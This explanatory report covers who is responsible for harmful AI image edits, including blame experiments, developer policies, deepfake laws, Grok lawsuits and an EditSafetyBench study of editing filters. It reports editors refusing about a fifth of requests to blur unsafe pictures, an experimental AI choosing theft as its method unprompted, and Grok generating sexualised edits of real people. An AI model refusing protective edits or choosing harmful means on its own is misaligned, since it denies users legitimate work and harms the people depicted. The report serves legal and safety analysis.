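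Nissenbaum also warned against using the computer as a scapegoat. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal role but has no intentions. Nine News similarly blamed Photoshop's automation for Georgie Purcell's altered body. Cooper and colleagues add that companies can also scapegoat users by calling something misuse when an unclear or misleading design helped cause it.

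Philosophers disagree about what would make a machine a moral agent, so the bullet comparison may not hold for every future system. With today's AI editing tools, blaming the model achieves little in practice, because the model has no money to compensate anyone and the developer has to do any retraining.

Even when nobody is to blame, someone can still be responsible in other ways. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) summarises later work that divides Matthias's responsibility gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for one portrait that turned out badly by chance, but a company can still explain publicly how it happened and take responsibility for preventing another.

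### Whom people blame in experiments

No poll with a described sample seems to have measured whom the public blames for harmful AI edits. In January 2026, YouGov found that 87 percent of Britons thought AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of adults, and 96 percent said the same about children. But someone could give those answers and still place most of the blame on users. Experiments on other kinds of AI harm come closer to measuring blame.

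In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read a story about an AI system that steals money from bank accounts, then rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the theft, the average was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen theft as the method, the average was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The two versions resemble the difference between harm a user requests and harm an AI adds. Each version had only about 55 participants, but the differences were large.

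In another experiment, the researchers added a developer that had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants then rated the user's role lower, especially when the user had not asked for the theft, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. People seem to think blame can partly shift from one human to another, despite the philosophical case against this.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases and divided the fault in each among the victim, the user, the company offering the AI system, and the system itself. About 36 percent of those in the analysis gave the system some fault in at least one case. Participants blamed the system more often when it had leaked a manuscript or deleted a company's files than when a person had used it to fake a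 kidnapping.

The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same division in the manuscript case, and reacted differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
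| The remaining juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who assigned the company 55 percent of the blame moved the AI's whole share to it. The juror who chose 47 percent kept the proportions between the three parties the same. The juror who chose 30 percent reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with part of its share. Keeping the old proportions is enough to produce such a shift. Measured against those proportions, the victim or the user received extra blame in only 26 of 95 cases, though in 13 of those some of it went to the victim. People who ask why a woman posted her photo online similarly shift blame to the victim, and blaming Grok instead of xAI might make that easier. This remains a guess, because the mock jurors judged no image edits.

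### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI's Model Spec accepts a duty to prevent harm but does not settle who is to blame for it. One of the company's stated goals is to prevent its models from "causing serious harm to users or others". The spec recognises that an assistant can cause harm just by following instructions, which goes further than the neutral-tool argument. It treats execution errors as a separate risk, and one of its examples, inaccurate information about a person that spreads through social media, is close to added harm.

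OpenAI's Model Spec covers how the model should behave, its usage policies set out how people should use it, and testing and monitoring are meant to catch some of the remaining problems. The company argues that model behaviour alone can't remove every risk. This is reasonable when a photo's harm depends on where the user posts it, but it would be a poor excuse for a changed face, because no rule for users can prevent a change they didn't request. The Spec also aims to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, so it is not purely a statement of moral responsibility.

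Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, holds what a model does without instructions to a higher standard than what it does on request, and generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. It considers a financial adviser who makes bad investments unprompted more to blame than one who makes them on a client's orders, and a locksmith who breaks into a house more to blame than one who taught a burglar to pick locks, though all four may have done wrong.

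The distinction about instructions closely matches the one between added and requested harm. If a user asks only for a description and the model writes a caption mocking a stranger, no person chose the mockery. A user who asks for the mockery shares the blame, and the developer's part depends on whether the model should have refused.

The line between direct and facilitated harm is harder to draw for pictures. A sexualised edit does direct harm if making it already wrongs the woman shown, as the usual definition of non-consensual intimate imagery implies, even though the user asked for it. If it wrongs her only when someone posts it, the model has facilitated the harm. By contrast, Olivia Reingold did not ask ChatGPT to invent details of the handbag when it sharpened her photo, so the stricter standard for uninstructed acts applies, but the details misled readers only because she chose to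 post them.

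## Who is legally responsible

Olivia Reingold may deserve criticism for the invented details of the handbag, but it is hard to name a law she broke. Legislators have responded to AI editing mainly with rules on sexual pictures, which now impose separate duties on users, platforms and developers. People who object to other edits mostly have to rely on older laws written for newspapers, shops and databases.

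### What users may not make or share

Criminal laws on fake intimate pictures differ on whether making one is in itself an offence and on what a prosecutor must prove about the user's state of mind. The table covers pictures of adults.

| Place | Making the picture | Sharing it | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | No general offence | Offence since May 2025 | The user knowingly published it, and either meant to cause harm or did cause it |
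| England and Wales | Offence since February 2026, as is asking for one | Offence since January 2024 | The user acted intentionally and did not reasonably believe that the person consented |
| Australia (federal law) | No separate offence | Offence since September 2024 | The user knew that the person did not consent, or was reckless about it |

The American offence, created by the Take It Down Act, covers a "digital forgery", meaning a fake intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. The definition expressly includes altered photographs. The picture must show nudity or sexual conduct, so the Act does not cover a realistic edit of a woman in a bikini. It also excludes cartoons, because a viewer could tell them from real pictures. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult. A user who posts a nude edit as a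 joke can be guilty if it causes harm, even if the user did not intend any.

The law in England and Wales covers more. "Intimate" can include a person wearing only underwear, though it is less clear when a bikini counts. Making such a picture is an offence even if the user keeps it on their own phone, and the prosecutor doesn't have to prove a sexual or malicious motive. This fits the view that the edit itself wrongs the person shown. Requesting such a picture is a separate offence, so when a user asks a chatbot for one, a court need not decide whether the user or the software "created" it.

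Australia's federal offence carries up to six years in prison, or seven if the person who shared the picture also made or altered it. Several states also punish making such a picture. The online safety regulator can seek a financial penalty through a civil case. In September 2025, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake images of several women.

All three legal systems would usually excuse a user whose editing tool unexpectedly produced an intimate picture, because the user did not intend to create one. For example, someone might ask a tool to extend a cropped photo and get back a naked torso. The user loses this excuse if they see the result and then post it.

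Companies can also sue their users. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* describes a Texas case in which xAI alleges that a man uploaded ordinary photos of many adults and minors between December 2025 and February 2026 and had Grok sexualise them. According to the complaint, Grok refused some of his prompts. The refusals support xAI's claim that he knowingly broke its rules, but they may also help people suing xAI, who can ask why the company did not close his accounts sooner.

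### What platforms must remove and prevent

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required services that mainly host users' content to provide a way to report intimate pictures, real or fake, posted without consent. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to take the picture down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

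The duty starts only when someone complains, so it does not prevent the first post, and a victim has to find the picture before she can report it. The Act also obliges X to remove a picture only if it shows nudity or sexual conduct. Hendrix (2026) recounts how a woman posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She became the lead plaintiff in a class action, but the Act may not require X to remove a picture like that one.

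The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, even before anyone complains. They must also remove such content quickly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, after the company gave a first response that Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes as unsatisfactory.

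Ofcom's investigation of X was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, but X then fixed this fault, which was unrelated to Grok. Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from harmful content without making findings on them. It is concentrating on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

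Ofcom is investigating X as a platform, and MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the inquiry excludes xAI. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users encounter each other's content, search services and pornography sites. The separate Grok app may fit none of these descriptions when a user makes a picture alone. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. AI Forensics had found the most explicit results on that service. The user could still be guilty of the creation offence, and the UK's data-protection regulator is conducting its own investigation.

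In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from new features. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings on whether X had done this before adding Grok's functions. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Irish data-protection authority, which supervises X because X's European company is in Dublin, opened a separate inquiry in February. Tech Policy Press treats the episode as a test of whether existing EU law can prevent and address such images. Neither case seems to have produced a decision by early December, and the Digital Services Act sets no deadline for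 one.

Other investigations have moved slowly too. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported in April that inquiries in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California were continuing. In France, where the inquiry is criminal, Elon Musk did not answer a summons from prosecutors that month.

### Section 230 and the edited photograph

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents US courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory photo on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network.

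The protection applies only to content from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. A picture can therefore have more than one provider, and a company that is one of them loses its protection for that picture.

Almost any website helps to develop its users' content in a loose sense, such as by displaying it, so courts needed a narrower test. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a service is responsible if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The website had required people looking for housing to state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to match them. The law did not protect the website for those questions, though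 it did for an open comment box, because users decided for themselves what to write.

In an example from the same judgment, a website that corrects the spelling in a user's message, or shortens it, keeps its protection for anything unlawful that was already there. But if a user writes that a named man "did not steal the artwork" and the website deletes "not", the website has made an innocent message libellous and is responsible for it.

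In carried harm, the harmful content comes from the user, as when someone uploads a defamatory leaflet and a model corrects its grammar. If the software instead translates a user's innocent greeting as a threat, the software is the source, and this is added harm. Requested harm is harder to attribute, as when a user uploads a clothed portrait of a neighbour and asks for a nude version.

One argument is that the result is the user's content, because the user chose both the photograph and the change. This is a legal version of the neutral-tool defence. In this respect the instruction box resembles the open comment box in *Roommates*. People don't regard the maker of a word processor as the author of a libel typed on it. Another part of the argument is that if a company became responsible whenever its software carried out an unlawful instruction, services would have to refuse many lawful requests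 to protect themselves.

The opposing argument is that the user and the company both developed the picture, which is enough for the company to lose protection. The user provided a clothed portrait and a short sentence, neither of which shows the neighbour naked. The model generated the naked body, which makes the picture unlawful. Unlike a word processor, which displays the letters its user types, an image editor produces thousands of details that the user never specified. The argument is stronger when Grok's own account posts the result.

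The second argument seems better for generative editors, because it fits the words "in whole or in part" and because the unlawful feature is new. At the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have said that it should not cover generative AI. Neither his remark nor the drafters' later opinion binds a court.

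In *Bouck v. Meta*, an advertising dispute that has come closer to a ruling, investors allege that Meta knowingly took part in a stock fraud advertised on its platforms. A federal judge in California dismissed parts of the case in March but found a factual dispute over whether Meta's AI tools had materially contributed to the advertisements (Atkins, *AI Tools May 'Disrobe' Meta Of Section 230 Shield, Judge Says*, 2026). The judge had to accept the investors' allegations as true at that stage, and the decision doesn't bind other courts (Katten, *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026). The investors can proceed with their remaining claims but have not yet proved them.

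A later ruling in a different set of cases may matter more in practice. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against decisions denying it Section 230 protection, holding that the court had no jurisdiction to hear such appeals at that stage (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Nguyen, 2026). A company in the western states that loses the Section 230 argument early will therefore usually have to continue with the case, including handing over internal documents, before an appeal court considers the question.

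If a company loses Section 230 protection, the victim can argue her case, but to hold the company liable she must still show that it broke a law.

### Is Grok a defective product?

Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok generated sexually explicit pictures of her without her consent (Delouya and Gold, *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*). Her lawyers argue that Grok is a badly designed product. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design?*, discusses this strict liability claim, under which a victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She must show roughly that the design was not reasonably safe, that a safer one was feasible, and that the defect was a substantial cause of her injury.

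The requirement of a safer design is probably the easiest for her to meet. Competing chatbots declined the requests that Grok accepted in the Reuters test, and X introduced restrictions within weeks. The user's role in the harm is not a complete defense for xAI either, because under product law, designers often have to allow for foreseeable misuse. Misuse of Grok was plainly foreseeable by the first week of January.

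Other parts of the claim are harder. Product liability developed around objects such as cars and power tools, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed design claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but that case involved a teenager's death. St. Clair's main injuries are distress and damage to her reputation, which courts in product liability cases have traditionally been more reluctant to compensate than physical injuries.

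The design argument also offers a way around Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after a crash that killed three young men. The parents claimed that the filter encouraged dangerous driving, which did not depend on anything anyone had published. xAI can reply that a picture, unlike the filter, injures only through its content. St. Clair could answer that a tool that makes such pictures on request is unsafe before anyone posts one. She won't need this argument if the picture counts as xAI's own content.

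She also claims that Grok is a public nuisance, a legal category that traditionally covered things like polluted rivers and blocked roads. This claim is attractive because, as Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* explains, success could let a court order changes to Grok that benefit everyone, which other kinds of lawsuit seldom achieve.

The parties and courts spent much of the first year on where the case should be heard. xAI countersued, arguing that St. Clair had accepted terms that require users to sue in Texas. According to Ars Technica, xAI had updated those terms the day after she gave the company notice. She told Fortune (2026) that the terms are irrelevant because her case concerns pictures that other people made of her, not her own use of the platform. *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (Mealey's,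 2026) reports that in January a federal judge denied her request for immediate protection but ordered xAI to explain why the court should not grant it. In July, a judge refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas while she asked a higher court to stop it, according to *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). In August, xAI was defending its suit against her in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

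In the San José class action, by contrast, the judge declined in late September to pause the case or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. The complaint calls Grok "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase from product law quoted in *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that four plaintiffs are suing under pseudonyms. xAI had argued that the three who used X accepted its terms by twice clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers had replied that the company had not shown which screens each plaintiff saw, and that one of them had joined in 2009 under terms that did not mention future revisions.

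The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to use X. She says a relative used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. The person in a picture often has no account with the service that altered it, and it is hard to see how she could have agreed to its terms. If courts hold other victims to those terms because they have accounts, two women with identical complaints could have different rights.

Several suits concern children. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March, claiming that its tools turned real photos of them into explicit images (Loller, 2026). Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, treats the case as a possible test of Section 230. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that two more plaintiffs joined in July and that the suit now also names Stability AI, the company behind Stable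 Diffusion. Stability AI has published models that anyone can download, so the case could show how far a developer is responsible for copies it no longer controls. Potts Law Firm, which represents an Arkansas family, has announced another suit against xAI and X.

None of these cases seems to have reached a ruling on whether Grok is defective. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned technology that generates a realistic intimate body part that was not in the original image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech.

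On 4 September, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's argument was likely to succeed, and xAI has appealed. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that even readers who dislike both Musk and nudification apps should take the free-speech objection seriously, because the law is not narrowly tailored to its target. American courts usually require narrow tailoring when a law restricts speech based on its content.

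### The European ban on nudification systems

The EU ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers non-consensual sexual and intimate content and child sexual abuse material (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). For adults, the provision covers systems that generate or alter realistic pictures, video or sound showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. It requires consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The person must consent to that particular generation or manipulation, not just to the original photo.

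The ban covers three groups, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026):

- companies that put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content;
- companies that put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it;
- deployers (professional users), if they use a system to make it.

The rule on safety measures matters most for ordinary image editors. A nudification app has an obvious purpose, but a company that sells a general editor can say it never intended people to use it to create nude images of others. Under the ban, lack of intent does not excuse the company if it did too little to prevent that use. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the technical safeguards the ban expects. The highest fine is €35 million or 7 percent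 of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

It is still unclear how much protection counts as reasonable. No filter stops every attempt, so a ban on every system that someone could misuse would cover nearly all capable editors. The Commission has published draft guidelines, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply before they have the final guidance. This is hardest for developers of downloadable models, who can't monitor how their models are later used.

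The EU's ban on "nudifier" apps prohibits "use", but the AI Act exempts individuals from the obligations of deployers when their activity is purely personal and non-professional. A man who makes one false intimate picture of his neighbour at home probably benefits from that exemption, although *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual 'nudifier apps'* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes the ban as covering people who create such content as well as companies. If he shares the picture, it becomes a matter for criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the publication of manipulated intimate material that is likely to cause serious harm, but gives them until June 2027 to do so.

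Bikini edits, which set off much of the outcry in January, may fall outside this ban too. A picture of a woman in an ordinary swimsuit does not show her intimate parts, and standing on a beach is not sexually explicit activity.

### Remedies for a lightened face or a mocking meme

No comparable statute protects a person whose skin an AI editor lightened. The EU's labelling rule requires disclosure that software altered a picture, but it doesn't give people a right to an unaltered face. The older law that might help depends on whether the complaint is about reputation, unequal treatment or control over personal data.

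**Defamation** law protects reputation against false statements of fact that reach other people. It is poorly suited to edits that lighten someone's skin. If the editor shows the picture only to the person in it, no false statement has reached anyone else. If a friend posts it, the picture is false but doesn't suggest anything discreditable, and a court should not treat one skin colour as more reputable than another.

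Defamation claims over memes usually fail for a different reason, which is that viewers don't take memes as statements of fact. The caption suggesting that the woman in the yellow coat enjoyed watching a man bleed is cruel, but most readers would recognise it as a joke about a sandwich. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) gives parodies of public figures especially strong protection, even against claims for emotional distress. In England, a claimant must also show that the publication caused serious harm to her reputation, or was likely to. The night guard might meet that test in a claim against his daughter, who captioned his photo "Head of Security", if his employer believed the caption and fired him.

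The best claim would come from a case like Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning". The Hebrew translation, which meant "attack them", falsely portrayed a real man as dangerous, and other people read it. In an American court, Section 230 should be a weak defence, because no user wrote the Hebrew words. The man would still have to show fault. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled this way partly because OpenAI had warned about errors and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it, whereas the police who read Facebook's translation did believe it.

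Even a good libel claim may fail when the publisher is the federal government. The White House published an altered photo that misrepresented how Nekima Levy Armstrong behaved during her arrest. But the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs, excludes libel, so she would need another legal basis.

Skin lightening looks more like **discrimination**, since AI editors lighten some groups' skin more than others'. American federal law is of limited use. One civil-rights statute bars racial discrimination in making contracts, but a claimant has to prove that the discrimination was intentional, and a model's drift towards common faces doesn't prove that its developer intended to discriminate.

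British and EU law also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which a business applies the same practice to everyone but puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose a British woman of Indian descent pays for a professional headshot and gets back an image with lighter skin and different features. She could cite Seo and colleagues, who found that editors changed apparent race far more often for Indian faces than for White ones. The company might cite Nair and colleagues, who found that most editors carried out requested changes about equally well for different groups. It could also argue that the practice was a proportionate way of providing a useful service. That argument would be weaker if the company could reduce the problem by adding one sentence about the person's appearance, as Seo and colleagues did.

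No court seems to have decided such a case. The nearest British example is a work-related claim by Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier, who alleged that the company's facial checks discriminated against him. Uber settled in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the software was discriminatory. An ordinary user disputing one portrait would also have to pay for expert evidence about a model that only its developer can fully inspect.

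**Data protection** law may be more practical in Europe. A recognisable photo is personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate for the purpose they use it for. If a woman asks a service to sharpen her portrait and it changes her nose, she can fairly argue that the result is inaccurate. The company could reply that she asked for a new picture, not a record of how she looks, but that is more convincing for a cartoon than for a sharpened photo. She can ask for correction or deletion without a lawyer and complain to a regulator for free. However, correcting one portrait does not retrain the model, so the next one may have the same fault.

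The GDPR also allows compensation for distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the distress needn't reach any minimum level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove that she suffered it. The EU's new product-liability rules are narrower. They apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and cover psychological harm only when it is medically recognised, so feeling insulted by a portrait will not qualify.

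The target of a meme can also use the GDPR. Its exemption for purely personal activity covers a joke in a family chat but generally not one posted publicly. The target can ask the poster or the platform to delete the meme. They may refuse if freedom of expression outweighs the target's interests, which is more likely for a joke about a minister's speech than for one about a private person's lunch. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR.

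Some American states protect people against commercial use of their likeness. The two Stanford students whose faces the housing department slimmed might have a claim under California's law if a court regarded the banner as advertising. Billy Ramirez would have more difficulty, because the department removed his likeness instead of using it.

American legislators can't simply extend the rules on intimate pictures to every misleading or insulting edit. A California law required large platforms to act against deceptive AI content about elections, but a federal judge struck it down in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that the challengers, who included a satire site, argued that the law would chill political speech and conflicted with Section 230. A law against memes that mock people would face the same objections and would probably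 cover more satire than the California law did.

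## What image-editing filters catch and miss

A service that wants to keep fake intimate pictures or vicious memes off its site relies mostly on filters to find the requests that would produce them. With image editing, it can check the instruction, the source image, the two together, or the result.

### Where a service can check

Three users might ask an editor to change the same photograph of an injured man on the kerb at a street protest. One wants it brightened, another wants the man's face blurred, and the third wants his injuries to look worse and funnier.

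A filter that checks only the wording of the instruction can stop the third request before editing begins. It cannot detect harm carried over from the original image, because the instruction "brighten this" is the same whether the photo shows an injured man or a birthday cake.

A check on the source image can find the blood, but by itself it ignores the instruction and so treats all three users alike, including the one who is trying to protect the man. That is right for material nobody should process for any reason, such as child sexual abuse material. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card (a technical description) for a classifier that looks for such material in images. For most other pictures, a check should also take the instruction into account.

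Checking the source and instruction together can distinguish blurring from mockery. It is also the earliest point at which a service could detect an insult like the compliment on the skunk photo, where the picture and the words are harmless separately. But this check can't account for facts missing from both the source and the instruction, such as whether the man agreed to the edit or where the user will post it.

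A filter that checks the edited image can catch some harm added by the edit, such as a naked torso that appears when someone extends a cropped photo. But it can't detect that the editor has lightened a woman's skin unless it compares the result with the source. If the source already contains a problem and the edit is neutral, the two images look much alike, so a filter that missed the problem in the source will probably miss it in the result.

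OpenAI uses all of these checks. It says that in ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model first compares the request with the company's policies. A second model, trained to reason about intent and policy, then checks all the text and pictures going into the image generator, and checks the finished picture before the user gets it. OpenAI also lists a combined analysis of picture and prompt to find malicious edits. The equivalent list in the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) did not include this analysis.

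According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for programmers, the moderation filter that Chu and colleagues used on text can also score pictures for sexual content, violence and self-harm. It checks only text for hate, harassment, advice on crime, and sexual content involving minors, and a picture sent without words scores zero in these categories. A racist caricature with no caption would therefore score zero for hate.

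The guide's sample picture, a frame from a war film, scores 0.86 out of 1 for violence. The score is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the scene is fiction. OpenAI tells programmers to treat such scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

### How EditSafetyBench separates the picture from the words

Yang and colleagues tested how much deployed editors take the picture into account. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, contains 660 pictures from an existing collection, with 30 safe and 30 unsafe in each of 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, public health and spam. Half of the pictures are AI-generated. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers ran the collection through OpenAI's moderation filter and chose the safe pictures with the lowest scores and the unsafe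 ones with the highest.

The researchers paired every picture with the same nine instructions. Three are neutral, such as cropping. Three are meant to reduce risk by making the picture safer for a general audience, obscuring anything harmful, or blurring private or identifying details. The other three are openly unsafe and call for making unsafe content more prominent, adding some, or making it more persuasive. The researchers have withheld the wording of these three.

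This produced 5,940 requests, which the researchers sent to four systems. They used programming interfaces to reach Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, and Alibaba's commercial Qwen editor. The fourth system, which they ran on their own machines, was the downloadable model on which the Qwen editor is based.

Using identical instructions for safe and unsafe pictures makes the comparison fair. Suppose the researchers had written "brighten this wedding photo" for a safe picture and "brighten this photo of a beating" for an unsafe one. A filter that read only the words might block the second request, and it would look as if it had recognised the violence in the picture. With identical instructions, such a filter blocks safe and unsafe pictures at the same rate, so any difference between the rates must come from the pictures. The drawback is that some instructions fit the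 safe pictures badly, such as a request to make unsafe content more prominent.

| Request | Gemini blocked | GPT blocked | Qwen service blocked | Local Qwen blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral edit, safe picture | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Neutral edit, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Risk-reducing edit, safe picture | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Risk-reducing edit, unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
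| Openly unsafe edit, safe picture | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Openly unsafe edit, unsafe picture | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

Gemini blocked 87.1 percent of the openly unsafe instructions and GPT blocked 81.6 percent, counting safe and unsafe pictures together. In both systems, the instruction affected blocking far more than the picture did. With a safe picture, changing the instruction from neutral to openly unsafe raised the share of blocked requests by about 75 percentage points. With a neutral instruction, replacing the safe picture with an unsafe one raised it by only 14 to 16 points. When the instruction was openly unsafe, the share blocked was almost the same for safe and unsafe pictures.

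Yang and colleagues call this pattern "text-aware, vision-blind", though "blind" is a little strong for a gap of 14 to 16 points. Both systems refused about a fifth of requests to blur or soften an unsafe picture. The wording can't be the main reason, because they blocked the same instructions about as rarely as neutral ones when the picture was safe. The more specific fault seems to be that they blocked some pictures regardless of the requested edit, so they refused people who wanted to hide something in an unsafe picture almost as often as people who wanted to make it clearer.

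Alibaba's commercial service had the opposite weakness. It blocked 11 to 12 percent of requests with unsafe pictures whether the instruction was neutral, protective or openly unsafe, and it let through 98 percent of openly unsafe instructions when the picture was safe. Yang and colleagues suggest that the service uses basic text filtering, but picture filtering fits these figures better. Nobody outside Alibaba can be sure, because the blocks appeared as technical errors that persisted when the researchers retried.

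The local copy of Qwen returned a picture for every request, so the service's blocks must come from something Alibaba has added around the model. Anyone who downloads the model gets it without that protection.

### Which pictures the filters recognised

The category results combine all nine instructions, a third of which were openly unsafe. A system that ignored the pictures and blocked most of the unsafe instructions would therefore still allow only about two thirds of the requests.

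Whether a picture was safe mattered most in the sexual category. Gemini allowed 65.2 percent of requests involving safe pictures in this category and 24.4 percent of those involving unsafe ones. For GPT, the share fell from 60.4 to 14.8 percent. At that rate, GPT blocked at least 78 percent of the neutral and risk-reducing edits to unsafe sexual pictures, so it must have refused many users who wanted to cover something up. Even Alibaba's service blocked 61.9 percent of requests involving unsafe sexual pictures, and these blocks made up about half of all its blocks on unsafe pictures.

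In the hateful category, GPT allowed 65.9 percent of requests for safe pictures and 68.1 percent for unsafe ones, so there is no sign that hateful content made it more likely to refuse. The difference was also small for pictures of illegal activity. Chu and colleagues found nearly the reverse for text, where language models repeated hateful material much less often than sexual material.

Yang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that companies have used nudity filters for over a decade, while hatred depends more on context. The same symbol can appear in a museum display and in a threat. OpenAI's moderation filter doesn't score pictures for hate at all, which is consistent with this explanation, though the company may use other filters inside its own editor.

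Of the two American systems, GPT allowed 70.4 percent of requests involving unsafe political pictures, and Gemini allowed 34.8 percent. GPT's figure is close to the highest possible if it blocked openly unsafe instructions at its usual rate. If Gemini also blocked those instructions at its usual rate, it must have refused about half of the neutral and risk-reducing edits as well. The companies' written policies would suggest the opposite result, because by the researchers' reading, OpenAI explicitly prohibits this kind of political content, while Google's policy doesn't mention it.

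Gemini's result may not be the better one, though. The benchmark takes its definitions from a 2022 OpenAI content policy, under which political content includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests, so an ordinary photo of a demonstration could count as unsafe. The public health category includes people who are ill. A sensible service might allow some of the edits that the benchmark counts as missed.

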